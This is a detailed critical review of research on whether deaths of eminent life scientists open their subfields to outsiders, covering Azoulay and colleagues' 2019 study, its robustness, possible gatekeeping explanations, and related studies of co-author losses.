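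Citations measure attention, and a weakness of this ranking is that it compares each paper with all of biomedicine instead of its own speciality. If a cancer biologist starts publishing on yeast and the many cancer researchers follow the work into that field, the paper will rank higher than an equally good one by a yeast specialist. Some of the apparent quality of the newcomers' papers could therefore come from the size of the audience they brought with them. The study has no independent judgement of quality, such as expert ratings or later replications, to show how much of it does.

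### Old questions, outside sources

The new papers were mostly about the subfield's central topics. The number of non-collaborators' papers closest in content to the star's own paper rose by 10 to 12 percent, depending on the measure of closeness. The number of more distant papers did not clearly change.

The newcomers drew on different literature, however. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited at least one earlier paper from it did not rise. The number that didn't cite the star rose by 16 percent. The number that did cite the star also rose, by 8 percent, so the newcomers did not all ignore the star's work. In a typical subfield, about 30 percent of the extra papers would still have cited it.

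The new work also seems to have been more up to date. The number of papers with mostly recent references rose by 7 percent, while the number with older references did not rise. Papers with newly coined combinations of subject headings increased by 9 percent, against 3 percent for those with older combinations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about outside sources. Assuming the estimates are independent, the gap between recent and older references is about 1.7 times its standard error and the gap for subject headings about 1.2 times, compared with almost three times for the gap between papers with and without citations to the subfield.

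These changes did not overthrow a theory. Azoulay and colleagues checked this with the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The increase came from papers in the middle of the scale, and the most disruptive papers did not become more common. The researchers describe the result as many small revolutions, in which new ideas join old ones without necessarily displacing them. The subfields gained more varied approaches to the same problems, rather than the triumph of a truth over its opponents that Planck described, and the data do not show that the dead stars had been wrong.

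### Who the newcomers were

Azoulay and colleagues had expected a star's rivals within the subfield to take over. To test this, they calculated the share of each identifiable author's earlier papers that fell in the star's subfields.

| Share of an author's earlier papers in the star's subfields | Change in papers |
|---|---|
| None | +12% |
| Up to 6 percent | +10% |
| 6 to 37 percent | 0% |
| More than 37 percent | −7% (very imprecise) |

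The growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the area. Scientists who already worked in the field but had not collaborated with the star published no more than before, though they might have seemed the likely successors. The timing of the outsiders' arrival does not show why they had stayed away until then.

Few of the people who moved into these subfields were beginners. People publishing their first paper accounted for about 1 percent of the papers there, so even a large increase among them would hardly have changed the total. The newcomers were mostly established researchers from elsewhere, which fits Planck badly because he expected a new generation to grow up with the new idea. They fit Kuhn's description better, since he thought innovators tend to be either young or new to the field.

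The data provide only limited evidence about who had the ideas. Azoulay and colleagues could identify only US medical-school faculty and people with NIH grants, and only if their names were not too common, so a graduate student who later left academia would be missed. When a paper had several identifiable authors, it was classified by the one closest to the star's subfield. A paper that a student conceived and an experienced laboratory head signed would therefore count as the head's work. The identification limits also affect the main result, because a foreign or industrial collaborator of the star counts as a non-collaborator. That error should be about as common in the comparison subfields, so it probably reduces the measured difference between collaborators and non-collaborators without creating the effect.

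Some of the newcomers also seem to have been future stars. In the 2018 version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues separated out papers by people who would later join a national academy or become Howard Hughes investigators. The number of these papers rose by 23 percent after a death, compared with 7 percent for papers by people who never received either honour, though the 23 percent figure is imprecise.

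### Sudden and expected deaths

Sudden deaths are a cleaner test than expected deaths because nobody can prepare for them. The two kinds of death give quite different estimates for the total number of papers by non-collaborators.

| | All papers | Bottom quarter by citations | Top 1 percent by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | +13.7% | +4% | +40% |
| Sudden deaths | +2.6% | −10% | +36% |

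After sudden deaths, the total number of papers changed little (95 percent interval: −7 to +13 percent). The overall increase of 8.5 percent therefore comes mostly from the fields of scientists who had been ill for some time. But highly cited papers increased by about the same amount after both kinds of death. The totals differ because little-cited papers appear to have become less common after sudden deaths and slightly more common after expected ones.

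Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their core results hold for both sudden and anticipated deaths. That is fair for highly cited papers, but it overstates the evidence on the total number of papers. Based on the sudden deaths alone, a star's death leads to more important papers and fewer minor ones in a subfield, but there is no good evidence that it changes the total.

The reason expected deaths would have the larger effect is unclear. If dying scientists used the time to install loyal successors, there should be fewer outsiders after an expected death, not more. Ill scientists might instead withdraw early and open up the field before they die, but the yearly figures show no steady rise in the years before death. The difference may also be due to chance, which alone would produce a gap this large (about 1.7 times its standard error) roughly one time in ten.

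### The effect came from stars who died younger

Azoulay and colleagues split the stars at the median age of death and found that papers by non-collaborators rose more after the younger deaths. The increase was 11 percent where the star died before 61, and 1 percent, with an interval from −7 to +9 percent, where the star was 61 or older. Planck's remark suggests the opposite pattern, since it brings to mind an old professor whose death lets younger researchers get on with their work.

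Older leaders may already have handed over much of their work, so their deaths removed less. Their subfields might also have been less attractive to newcomers. The study does not separate these explanations, and the difference between the age groups is again only about 1.7 times its standard error. Still, the study has the least evidence of change after deaths at the end of a full career, which most resemble the ones Planck had in mind. People who cite it to argue that science must wait for its old guard to die are relying on an average that comes mostly from people in their forties and fifties.

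### How far the estimate depends on the method

Azoulay and colleagues re-estimated the change in non-collaborators' papers under many other choices. These are the most informative:

| Version | Coefficient (standard error) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.082 (0.029) | +8.5% |
| Much larger subfields, averaging 891 papers | 0.120 (0.026) | +12.7% |
| Leaving out deaths from heart attacks | 0.093 (0.030) | +9.7% |
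| One comparison subfield per death-affected subfield, instead of ten | 0.049 (0.034) | +5.0% |
| No comparison subfields | 0.058 (0.034) | +6.0% |
| All of a star's subfields merged into one | 0.249 (0.055) | +28.3% |

If challengers were already breaking an eminent scientist's hold on a field, the stress might have contributed to a fatal heart attack. The change in the field would then have helped cause the death, rather than the other way around. Leaving out deaths from heart attacks makes the estimate slightly larger, so such stress is unlikely to explain the result.

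Every version gives an increase, which is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but the size varies. With one comparison subfield instead of ten, the estimate drops to 5 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to the smaller sample, which is reasonable but doesn't explain the lower estimate. They did not rely on the version without comparison subfields because it shows a trend before the deaths.

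The estimate of how much a field grows after a star's death depends heavily on whether each star's subfields are merged. It is 8.5 percent in the main analysis, which lets a star with many subfields count many times, and 28 percent when each star has one combined field. The published article describes the two results as quite similar in magnitude, which is hard to accept when one is more than three times the other.

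Azoulay and colleagues also checked their results using the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves much like a logarithm but is defined at zero. *Logs with zeros?* (2022), a paper on statistical methods, shows that results from such functions depend on the units of measurement whenever a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero. In its test on the study's public data, multiplying the number of papers by 100 moved one estimate from 0.003 to 0.017. It is unclear which result this test concerns, because 0.003 matches none of the three estimates of this kind in the 2018 version. The criticism does not affect the main results, because the Poisson model behind them estimates a ratio of ratios, which stays the same when every count is multiplied by 100.

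### Beyond the life sciences

All of this evidence comes from US academic biomedicine, where many medium-sized laboratories work in small, separate specialities and mostly depend on one funder. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to other sciences. In particle physics, outsiders cannot simply move in after a death, because they need time on a machine that insiders control. In pure mathematics, where people work alone or in very small groups, a leader may have less to hold together. A tenth of the subfields in the data relied heavily on clinical trials, and these are the closest to big science. The estimated increase in them was 9 percent, about the same as elsewhere, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

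The study also counts papers within subfields, which does not measure the overall gain to science. Non-collaborators did not clearly publish more in total after a star's death, so at least some of their extra papers in the star's subfields probably replaced work on other topics.

### Later work with the same data

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin put their data in a public archive in December 2019, under the title *Replication data for: Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* No independent replication of the main result seems to have appeared between 2020 and 2026, either by rebuilding the sample from scratch or by repeating the design on deaths after 2003 or in another country. This gap matters because people cite the result so confidently, and especially because the total effect is weak among sudden deaths.

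Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) extended the original study with a different aim in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*. They wanted to predict which subfields would suddenly lose attention, so they rebuilt the subfields around 28,504 of the original papers and followed their citations to 2019. They defined a collapse as a two-year drop in citations that ranked among the most extreme 0.5 percent, and found 4,480 subfields that met this definition. The risk of collapse was higher where the citations had come mainly from a close circle of connected researchers.

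Their model includes a term for the death of a star scientist. After a death, the odds of a collapse were about 13 percent lower than in the comparison subfields, but the interval runs from 26 percent lower to 3 percent higher. This is equally compatible with newcomers keeping a subfield alive and with no effect. The result could not confirm or refute the original finding, because a collapse in citations is a different outcome from a change in who publishes.

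Kang and colleagues also found that subfields were more likely to collapse when stars had written a larger share of the papers. Their leading example is research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells, a subfield dominated by Piero Anversa of Harvard. He sat on editorial boards and grant panels and reviewed hundreds of papers for one of the field's main journals. He lost his hold on the field while still alive, after researchers outside his network could not reproduce the findings. Journals retracted more than 30 papers, citations to the subfield fell sharply, and Anversa had to leave Harvard.

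## Why outsiders had stayed away

Most of the outsiders who moved into a dead star's subfields already had careers elsewhere, so they could presumably have moved sooner. Azoulay and colleagues considered whether the star's power over grants and journals, the star's reputation, or the star's surviving colleagues had kept them out. To test this, they mainly divided the subfields into two groups, such as those of more-cited and less-cited stars, and estimated the effect of a death in each.

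These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the date of a star's death is close to random, while the star's funding and how close-knit the subfield is are not. Subfields with heavily funded stars may also be larger, younger or more expensive to work in, and any of these could explain why more newcomers arrive there. Azoulay and colleagues therefore call the results correlations rather than causal effects.

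### Few stars held formal power

The most direct ways for a star to block outsiders would be to edit a journal or sit on a study section, an NIH panel that judges grant applications. But in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a study section, and another three edited a journal. Excluding these six hardly changes the results.

The count of editors may be too low. Azoulay and colleagues had no lists of editorial boards for the period, so they treated people who wrote many editorials as likely editors. When they checked 50 stars who had written none, they found one editor. At that rate, the deceased stars would include eight or nine more editors, which is still far too few to explain the increase in outsiders' papers.

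A bigger gap is that the study has no data on who reviewed what. A scientist can hold back a rival by writing a hostile anonymous review, without holding any official post. The study also counts panel seats only in a star's last five years, although a star who sat on a panel fifteen years earlier may have funded the people who now run the field. The evidence therefore rules out formal posts late in life as the explanation, but not other forms of gatekeeping.

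### Deterrence by reputation

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly chose to stay away because they were reluctant to challenge the field's leading figure. Azoulay gave a slightly different account in an interview for *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (American Economic Association, 2019). He said the whole community around a star deters outsiders, because it is more likely to have agreed on which questions to ask and how to study them.

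Similarly, a commenter on *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that junior neuroscientists, including those a star has trained, usually pick a topic that avoids conflict with the star, even if it is less promising. This is one person's impression, but publication records can't show this kind of loss, because nobody writes the papers on the avoided topics.

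If reputation deters outsiders, more of them should arrive after the death of a more eminent star. The table gives the coefficients for non-collaborators' papers, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is the gap between the two halves' coefficients divided by the standard error of that gap, treating the halves as independent. Chance alone produces a value of 2 or more about one time in twenty.

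| Measure of eminence | Lower half | Upper half | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH funding | 0.014 (0.040) | 0.162 (0.052) | 2.3 |
| Citations | 0.036 (0.042) | 0.125 (0.040) | 1.5 |
| Share of the subfield's papers | 0.063 (0.031) | 0.123 (0.045) | 1.1 |
| Number of publications | 0.059 (0.037) | 0.116 (0.050) | 0.9 |

After the death of a better-funded star, outsiders and other non-collaborators published 18 percent more than expected, compared with 1 percent after the death of a less-funded one. The increase was 13 percent for more-cited stars and 4 percent for less-cited ones. All four measures point the same way, but only the funding gap is too large to attribute easily to chance. A gap as large as the one for citations would arise by chance about one time in eight. Although the 13 percent estimate is clearly above zero and the 4 percent estimate isn't, that doesn't establish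 that the two differ. The four measures also overlap as evidence, since stars who publish more tend to collect more citations and grants.

The results for the most honoured scientists don't support the idea that fame itself keeps outsiders away. If it did, the deaths of the most famous scientists should have brought in the most outsiders. In the online appendix to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin give a separate estimate for the most famous people in their data, the members of the national academies and Howard Hughes investigators, who include the Nobel laureates. The estimated increase after their deaths is 3 percent, with an interval from −7 to +14 percent, which is too imprecise to exclude a large effect.

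Perhaps outsiders feared competition more than disapproval. A well-funded laboratory with many staff can finish a project before a newcomer has learned the methods, whether or not its head is famous. Another result in the appendix fits this reading. Azoulay and colleagues compared the newness of the subject headings on a star's recent papers with that of the headings on other people's papers in the same subfield. After the star's death, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by 21 percent in subfields where the star's work had been more up to date, and by 7 percent in the others. The difference is 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline statistical significance. Two other measures of how current the star's work was show smaller differences in the same direction.

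Azoulay and colleagues write that the largest gains came where the star "was presiding over an empire that was losing momentum". This description fits the subfields, since the increase was about twice as large where less of the work was recent (14 against 7 percent, though this gap too could be chance). But the stars' own work was, if anything, ahead of their neighbours', which makes it harder to see them as defenders of outdated ideas.

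### How the study measures a close-knit field

A star's death leaves the star's colleagues in place, and they may be enough to discourage newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues measured how coherent each subfield was before the death in three ways:

- **Closeness of content.** They ranked the subfield's papers by similarity to the star's original paper and took the score of the twenty-fifth. If even that paper is very similar, many people are working on nearly the same thing.
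- **Self-reference.** They calculated what share of the references in the subfield's recent papers pointed to other papers in the same subfield. The average was only 5 percent, so a "self-referential" subfield still cites mostly outside work.
- **Cliquishness.** Suppose that Ann has written papers with Bob, and Bob with Carol. The measure is how often, in such cases, Ann and Carol have also written together. A high figure means that people choose their coauthors from a small circle.

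Three more measures cover what the star's collaborators controlled: the number of editorials they wrote in the five years before the death (again a proxy for editorial posts), the number of them who sat on NIH study sections in those years, and their share of the subfield's NIH funding.

A field's coherence might discourage outsiders even if everyone in it is friendly. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that researchers who share techniques, assumptions, data and colleagues tend to confirm one another's findings and so feel more certain of them, even though the findings might not hold up under other methods. An outsider who uses a different method and gets a different answer would seem to contradict many successful replications. But a field may also be coherent because its approach works, in which case it has less need of outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues point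 out that control over entry may help a young field build on shared assumptions.

### Colleagues who may have kept outsiders out

Azoulay and colleagues looked for these barriers mainly among the more-cited half of the stars, because few outsiders arrived after the less-cited stars died. The table compares these results with those for the less-cited half, which are in the paper's appendix. "Low" and "high" refer to the level of the barrier named in each row. If barriers keep people out, the "high" figure should be smaller.

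| Barrier | More-cited stars: low | More-cited stars: high | Less-cited stars: low | Less-cited stars: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of content | 0.202 (0.038) | 0.067 (0.048) | 0.044 (0.052) | 0.024 (0.047) |
| Self-reference | 0.161 (0.053) | 0.096 (0.041) | −0.021 (0.047) | 0.128 (0.045) |
| Cliquishness | 0.129 (0.049) | 0.064 (0.052) | −0.018 (0.053) | 0.052 (0.040) |
| Collaborators' editorials | 0.147 (0.056) | 0.086 (0.048) | −0.041 (0.063) | 0.072 (0.052) |
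| Collaborators on grant panels | 0.134 (0.043) | −0.078 (0.095) | −0.003 (0.050) | 0.149 (0.083) |
| Collaborators' share of funding | 0.174 (0.051) | 0.084 (0.051) | 0.029 (0.049) | 0.055 (0.059) |

Among the more-cited stars, each of the six barriers is associated with less entry by outsiders. After the star's death, non-collaborators' papers rose by 22 percent in subfields with loosely related content and by 7 percent in those with closely related content. There was no increase where more of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels.

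The result for grant panels is the study's best evidence of gatekeeping, because panel members have power over other people's funding. However, it rests on few cases. Most subfields had no collaborator on a panel, so the "high" group is presumably those with at least one, and it contains only 9 percent of the more-cited stars' subfields. Entry into that group fell by an estimated 8 percent, but the interval runs from a 23 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. The data therefore can't rule out the ordinary 8.5 percent increase in the subfields where entry supposedly stopped.

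The gaps for content and for grant panels are each slightly more than twice their standard errors. The other four are between 0.8 and 1.3 times theirs, so chance could easily explain them. Azoulay and colleagues are more cautious about content, writing that none of the differences in coherence is statistically significant. They rely on all three measures pointing the same way.

Among the less-cited stars, five of the six measures show the opposite of the main results. Azoulay and colleagues mention two of these reversals, for self-reference and for grant panels, and the one for self-reference is as large relative to its standard error as any gap in the main results. They set these stars aside on the grounds that outsiders had no interest in the stars' subfields. But then colleagues would have had nobody to keep out, and the subfields should look alike whether or not colleagues had the means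 to do so. Instead, papers by non-collaborators rose by 16 percent where the lesser star's collaborators sat on grant panels and did not rise where they didn't.

Averaging the two halves of the sample, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives an increase of about 5 percent where collaborators sat on panels and 8 percent where they did not, which is no real difference. The gap remains for content, with increases of 16 percent in loosely related subfields and 5 percent in closely related ones, but it reverses for self-reference. Surviving collaborators may still have blocked outsiders in the fields of the most-cited stars, where there was more to protect, but the results for all the stars together give little reason to suspect it.

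The article and its appendix contain 24 of these two-way splits, including those by age and momentum. By chance, about one in twenty should show a gap of at least twice its standard error, which would be one or two of the 24. Four do, and one of those gaps is in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

### What the coherence measures may be picking up

The three coherence measures are almost uncorrelated with one another, so they can't all be measuring the same property. Closeness of content is partly a measure of size, because the twenty-fifth closest paper will be closer to the original in a subfield of 200 papers than in one of 40. A single paper with four authors links all four to each other, so fields that work in large teams look cliquish for that reason alone. The self-reference measure has an average slightly below zero in the appendix, which is impossible for a share of references,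 so it is unclear which version produced the estimates.

Closeness of content is the one measure that holds up across all the stars, but it is correlated with the star's share of a subfield's papers. Stars tended to have written a smaller share of the papers in closely packed subfields (the correlation is −0.34), and more outsiders arrived where the star's share had been large. The weaker entry into closely packed subfields might therefore reflect the smaller gap left by the star's death rather than hostility to outsiders. Analyzing both properties together could separate these explanations, but Azoulay and colleagues divided the data by one property at a time. They tried a model that would have handled such interactions, but it did not converge.

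### Other reasons for outsiders to arrive

Later writers often treat the barriers as established. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), for example, says that the star's death "lowered the barriers that held back relevant ideas from outsiders". Azoulay and colleagues encouraged this reading in the abstract of their working paper, where they wrote that intellectual, social and resource barriers "all impede entry" and that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The abstract of the published article says only that outsiders "appear reluctant to challenge leadership" while the star is alive. At least three other explanations, none of which involves a barrier, also fit the main result.

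Outsiders may have moved in because the star's death left work for them to do. The average star had written 15 percent of the papers in a subfield, and those projects stop after the death. A researcher elsewhere who had assumed that the star would answer the interesting questions now has a reason to try. This explanation and deterrence both predict the larger increases after the deaths of productive, well-funded and up-to-date stars. Stars who change topic while alive would help to tell the two explanations apart, because they stop producing papers on the old topic but keep their reputation and contacts. If outsiders move in as readily as they do after a death, they were taking up work the star had left, but if they still stay away, the star's presence was the obstacle.

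Some newcomers may also have been entering the subfield already, as the star's collaborators. The commenter on neuroscience says that people who want to work on a star's topic generally collaborate with the star. The study leaves out everything the star wrote, so it doesn't count these joint papers in the comparison subfields, where the star is alive. After a star dies, a newcomer who would have collaborated with the star publishes without them, and the study counts the paper as one by a non-collaborator. Part of the increase could therefore come from how the study counts papers. Azoulay and colleagues could check this by counting the living stars' papers with first-time coauthors from outside the subfield.

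Competition for grants may also have kept outsiders away. A dead star no longer competes for them, and of the four measures of eminence used to split the stars, funding produced the widest gap. If some of the money stayed close to the star's topic, outsiders may have moved into the field to seek it. Azoulay and colleagues found no sustained rise in the total grants of non-collaborators who had already worked in a star's subfields, so there is no sign that the money went to them. But that analysis excludes newcomers, who account for most of the extra papers.

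Records of grant applications, including unsuccessful ones, would distinguish several of these explanations. If reviewers had been turning outsiders away, the records would show outsiders applying before the death and succeeding more often after it with proposals of the same quality. If a star's death frees money, insiders should also succeed more often. If outsiders had been deterred or had seen no opening, more of them would apply after the death, and they would succeed about as often as before. Even these records would not fully separate deterrence from gatekeeping, since people who expect a hostile panel may never apply.

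### Influence after death

There is little evidence that a star's colleagues keep outsiders out after the star's death, but better evidence that they keep the star's work in circulation. In *Death of the Salesman, but not the Sales Force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) compared citations to the papers of 676 dead life scientists with citations to similar papers by living ones. Citations rose by 6.5 percent overall after a death, though this estimate is imprecise. The rise was 10 percent for the most-cited tenth of a scientist's papers and 49 percent for the least-cited tenth, for which a few extra citations are a large percentage increase. The rise lasted at least ten years. In a revised version with 720 deaths, they again found a lasting increase, strongest for little-noticed papers and for stars who died relatively young.

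They attribute the increase largely to obituaries and other memorials in scientific journals. Former collaborators and trainees wrote more than 70 percent of these, and people with no connection to the dead scientist wrote fewer than 10 percent. But the additional citations came about as much from strangers as from friends, which suggests that the memorials brought neglected papers to wider notice. Scientists with more memorials later received more citations, though people probably also write more memorials for scientists whose work is already attracting attention. Here colleagues promote work because of who wrote it, a kind of bias that can also help a false theory survive.

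After a star died, outsiders published more papers in the field and the star's work received more citations. Papers that cited the star and papers that did not both became more common. This is evidence against the idea that respect for the star's published work had kept outsiders away, because the extra attention to that work after the death should have kept them away too. Death ends the star's ability to answer critics, review their papers and compete with them, so any deterrent that disappears with the star is more likely to come from that ability than from the reputation of the work.

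The newcomers may eventually become obstacles themselves. Azoulay told the AEA that "The blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow." Some of them later won the highest honours, but the study's records end in 2006, too early to follow most of them to the end of their careers.

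## What is lost when a leading scientist dies

A star's death brings losses as well as openings for outsiders. The star's own work stops, and in the subfields of the 452 scientists who died, their former collaborators published about a fifth less than expected. In an earlier study, *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) tracked co-authors' output across all topics and found that it fell too, which suggests that work on other topics does not make up for the loss.

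### Co-authors did not recover

Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen by nearly the same criteria as in the 2019 study. Of these, 112 had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. The researchers found 5,267 of their co-authors in a census of US medical-school faculty, about 47 per deceased scientist, and could pair nearly all of them with a similar co-author of a living elite scientist. They measured each person's yearly output by counting papers, giving more weight to those in journals with a high impact factor, which reflects how often other papers cite a journal's average article.

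After a star's death, co-authors' output fell by 8.2 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent interval, 4 to 13 percent). Some of this fall came from the loss of papers written jointly with the star. Excluding those papers, output fell by 5.3 percent (interval, 1 to 10 percent). For a star with 47 co-authors, the 8.2 percent fall equals the yearly output of about four of them, although this counts a paper by several co-authors once for each.

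The gap became statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and it did not close. Azoulay and colleagues note that NIH grants usually run for three to five years, so co-authors may not feel the loss until they next apply for one. Grief is also hard to accept as the explanation for a permanent decline.

The breakup of teams explains only part of the loss, because most coauthors were no longer working with the star. The median number of joint papers was one, and the median time since the last was eight years. Coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star did not clearly lose more than the rest. They published about 6 percent more without the star than before, though that estimate is imprecise.

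The table compares different groups of co-authors. As before, a value of about 2 in the last column marks borderline significance.

| Characteristic | Change in output if yes | Change if no | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on topics close to the star's (top quarter) | −16.6% | −6.5% | 1.9 |
| Star was among the most cited (top quarter) | −11.0% | −3.3% | 1.7 |
| Star was among the best funded (top quarter) | −9.2% | −6.8% | 0.5 |
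| Worked at the same institution as the star | −4.9% | −8.8% | 1.0 |
| Had trained under the star | −3.0% | −8.2% | 0.8 |

The largest fall was among co-authors who worked on similar ideas. Azoulay and colleagues give the figure as 12.2 percent, but that is apparently only the additional fall in this group, and their coefficient implies 10.9 percent even for that. They conclude that co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. The deaths of well-funded stars and of former supervisors do not appear to have done more damage than other deaths, although they should have if stars had mattered mainly as a route to money and influence.

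That reading is reasonable, but it depends on two gaps that are both borderline. The evidence against gatekeeping is also weak in places. Co-authors lost no more when the star had recently sat on an NIH review panel, but only about five of the 112 stars had done so.

Co-authors may have lost something different from what outsiders gained. In the 2019 study, the star's funding was the best predictor of how many papers outsiders would add. Funding hardly matters for how much co-authors lost, and the star's citations seem to matter more. When a well-funded laboratory closes, it may leave room for newcomers without depriving the star's co-authors of many ideas.

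### Partners and critics

Losing a collaborator can reduce an inventor's earnings and output even when the collaborator was not eminent. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked US patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. These inventors had applied for an average of 2.5 patents each, so few were stars. Eight years after the death, their co-inventors were earning 4 percent less than comparable inventors, and the co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were down by 15 percent.

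Jaravel and colleagues also tracked people at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the deceased, and concluded that disruption at the firm did not cause the loss. Survivors who had collaborated most with the deceased lost most. Patents fell much less when joint patents were left out, so the main loss was inventions the pair would have made together. Jaravel and colleagues call what disappears team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge useful only within one partnership. It seems to build up as two people work together, and does not simply reflect a good match at the start.

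So the closeness of the partnership was the most important factor among inventors but made little difference among life scientists. Many of the scientists ran their own laboratories and had written only one paper with the star, years before, so they had little partnership to lose. Even so, the inventors' results mean that a fall in a surviving scientist's output is not in itself evidence that the dead colleague had exceptional ideas.

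Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, asked whether it matters how the dead scientist had treated other people. He studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, and measured helpfulness by how often papers in *The Journal of Immunology* thanked them. Helpfulness had little to do with success. In 1995, for example, the correlation between thanks and citations was only 0.17. Oettl sorted the scientists into four types:

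| Type | Productive? | Helpful? | Number | Change in co-authors' output, relative to the death of a nonstar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | Yes | Yes | 35 | −16% |
| Maven | No | Yes | 28 | −14% |
| Lone wolf | Yes | No | 17 | No distinct change |
| Nonstar | No | No | 69 | (baseline) |

Here too, output means papers weighted by journal impact, excluding those written with the dead scientist. Co-authors published as many papers as before, but in less prominent journals. The loss was greater when the dead scientist had given comments, criticism and advice than when the help was materials or technical work.

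Oettl's sample includes only 17 lone wolves, too few to show that their deaths did not harm their colleagues' work. He also acknowledges that people thank the powerful, so some of the scientists he counted as helpful may have been influential instead. But if he is right, the usual lists of stars, including those in both of Azoulay's studies, include some scientists whose colleagues will not miss their advice. The lists also omit the mavens, whose deaths appear to do almost as much damage as those of the all-stars.

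### Removal without death

In 1933 the Nazi government removed scientists from German universities for reasons unrelated to their research. A new civil-service law expelled anyone with a Jewish grandparent and anyone the government considered politically unreliable. Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese summary of research by the economist Fabian Waldinger, writes that the universities dismissed 13 to 18 percent of their researchers within two years. Some departments lost more than half their members while others at the same university lost none. The dismissed researchers had better records than average, and several held Nobel prizes. Most soon emigrated, and almost all joint work with the colleagues they left behind ended.

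Waldinger (2009) compared departments with many and few dismissals and found no sign that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed did worse after losing good colleagues in their department. Losing good co-authors, however, did reduce their output. The finding on colleagues agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, where sharing an institution with the star made no clear difference. According to *Peer Effects in Science*, an abstract of another version of Waldinger's research, the quality of a department's professors did matter a great deal to its doctoral students, who did not yet have a network elsewhere.

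*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals and the wartime bombing of university buildings on departments' output. Losing 10 percent of its scientists caused a lasting drop of 0.2 standard deviations in a department's output, while losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment caused a temporary drop of 0.05. Waldinger told Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run".

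A department can decline in this way even if every remaining professor works as well as before. It has lost the output of those who left, and Waldinger finds that stars are important for attracting other successful scientists, so the department also makes weaker hires afterwards.

This evidence bears only indirectly on Planck's claim. The dismissed scientists took their knowledge and reputations abroad, so other countries gained some of what Germany lost. They could still publish, criticise and answer critics, so their fields had not lost them even though their departments had. Waldinger also cautions, in a summary on a London School of Economics blog, that research now depends far more on expensive equipment than it did then.

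### More papers, but not clearly newer ideas

The measures of loss so far are counts of papers or patents, weighted by citations or journal. They do not show whether colleagues had been more original because of the star. Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) studied originality in the journals of the American Physical Society in *Don't follow the leader*. They defined superstars as the top 0.1 percent of authors by h-index (the largest number *h* such that the author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each), which gave 303 people out of 292,394. They measured a paper's innovation by counting the pairs of terms that appeared together for the first time in that paper.

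Physicists who often worked with or cited superstars published more and were cited more than others. Among those who cited a given superstar, the tenth who did so most often received about 40 percent more citations per paper than the half who did so least often. Their papers were also about 8 percent more similar to one another. Excluding papers they wrote with superstars, physicists close to a superstar did no better than other physicists, and sometimes worse.

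The result on innovation is less clear than the title suggests. In their abstract, Kelty and colleagues describe the work of people close to superstars as less innovative; in their introduction, as no more innovative; and in one set of results, as modestly more innovative. The safest summary is no clear gain. The study also did not test what happens when a superstar is removed, so it cannot show what the superstars caused. Physicists who keep citing the same person usually work on the same problem, which would make their papers similar even without that person's influence.

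The superstars introduced about ten times as many new combinations of terms as other authors, partly because they published much more. If that holds in other sciences, most of the originality lost when a star dies is the star's own, and colleagues lose mainly productivity and attention.

### Does science gain overall?

Azoulay and colleagues ended *Superstar Extinction* by speculating that for every circle of co-authors that shrinks after a death, another might slowly grow in its place. The 2019 study found such growth, which may or may not make up for the losses.

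After a star's death, non-collaborators' output in the average subfield rose by about four papers more than collaborators' output fell. But those totals leave out the star's own papers. Stars had written an average of 15 percent of the papers in a subfield, or roughly eleven papers on the same scale. Even if a star who lived would have written only half that share in later years, the loss would be larger than the net gain of four. This rough calculation suggests that a subfield's total output falls when its star dies.

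The outsiders' papers were probably not all additional, either. Non-collaborators' total output did not rise, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the new work in the star's subfields displaced work elsewhere. That result excludes the newcomers, who wrote most of the extra papers. They probably also gave up other work, since an established researcher has only so much time, but the study did not measure this directly.

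Displacement also weakens the argument based on the quality of the extra papers. These papers were unusually well cited, and some of their authors went on to win the highest honours, but such people would probably have written well-cited papers wherever they worked. A prominent paper in yeast genetics may have replaced one in cancer research, and a study limited to the star's subfields would miss that loss. To show an overall benefit, researchers would have to track the newcomers and check whether their work as a whole became more valuable after they moved.

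The baseline also matters. The gains seem to have been largest in subfields that were losing momentum just before the star died, and Azoulay and colleagues specify that newcomers improved on that final period. They think a star's contribution over a whole career is probably positive. A scientist can be very good for a field for thirty years and then stay five years too long, and only those last years bear on Planck's claim.

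The evidence for the losses is also firmer than the evidence for the gains. *Superstar Extinction* uses only sudden deaths, while in the 2019 study the rise in non-collaborators' papers came mostly after expected deaths, except among highly cited papers.

Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because keeping people out of a field may sometimes be useful. They argue that a young field may need a period in which everyone shares the same assumptions and methods, so that results build on one another. They also argue that the prospect of controlling a field may persuade scientists to take the risk of founding one, much as the prospect of a patent encourages invention.

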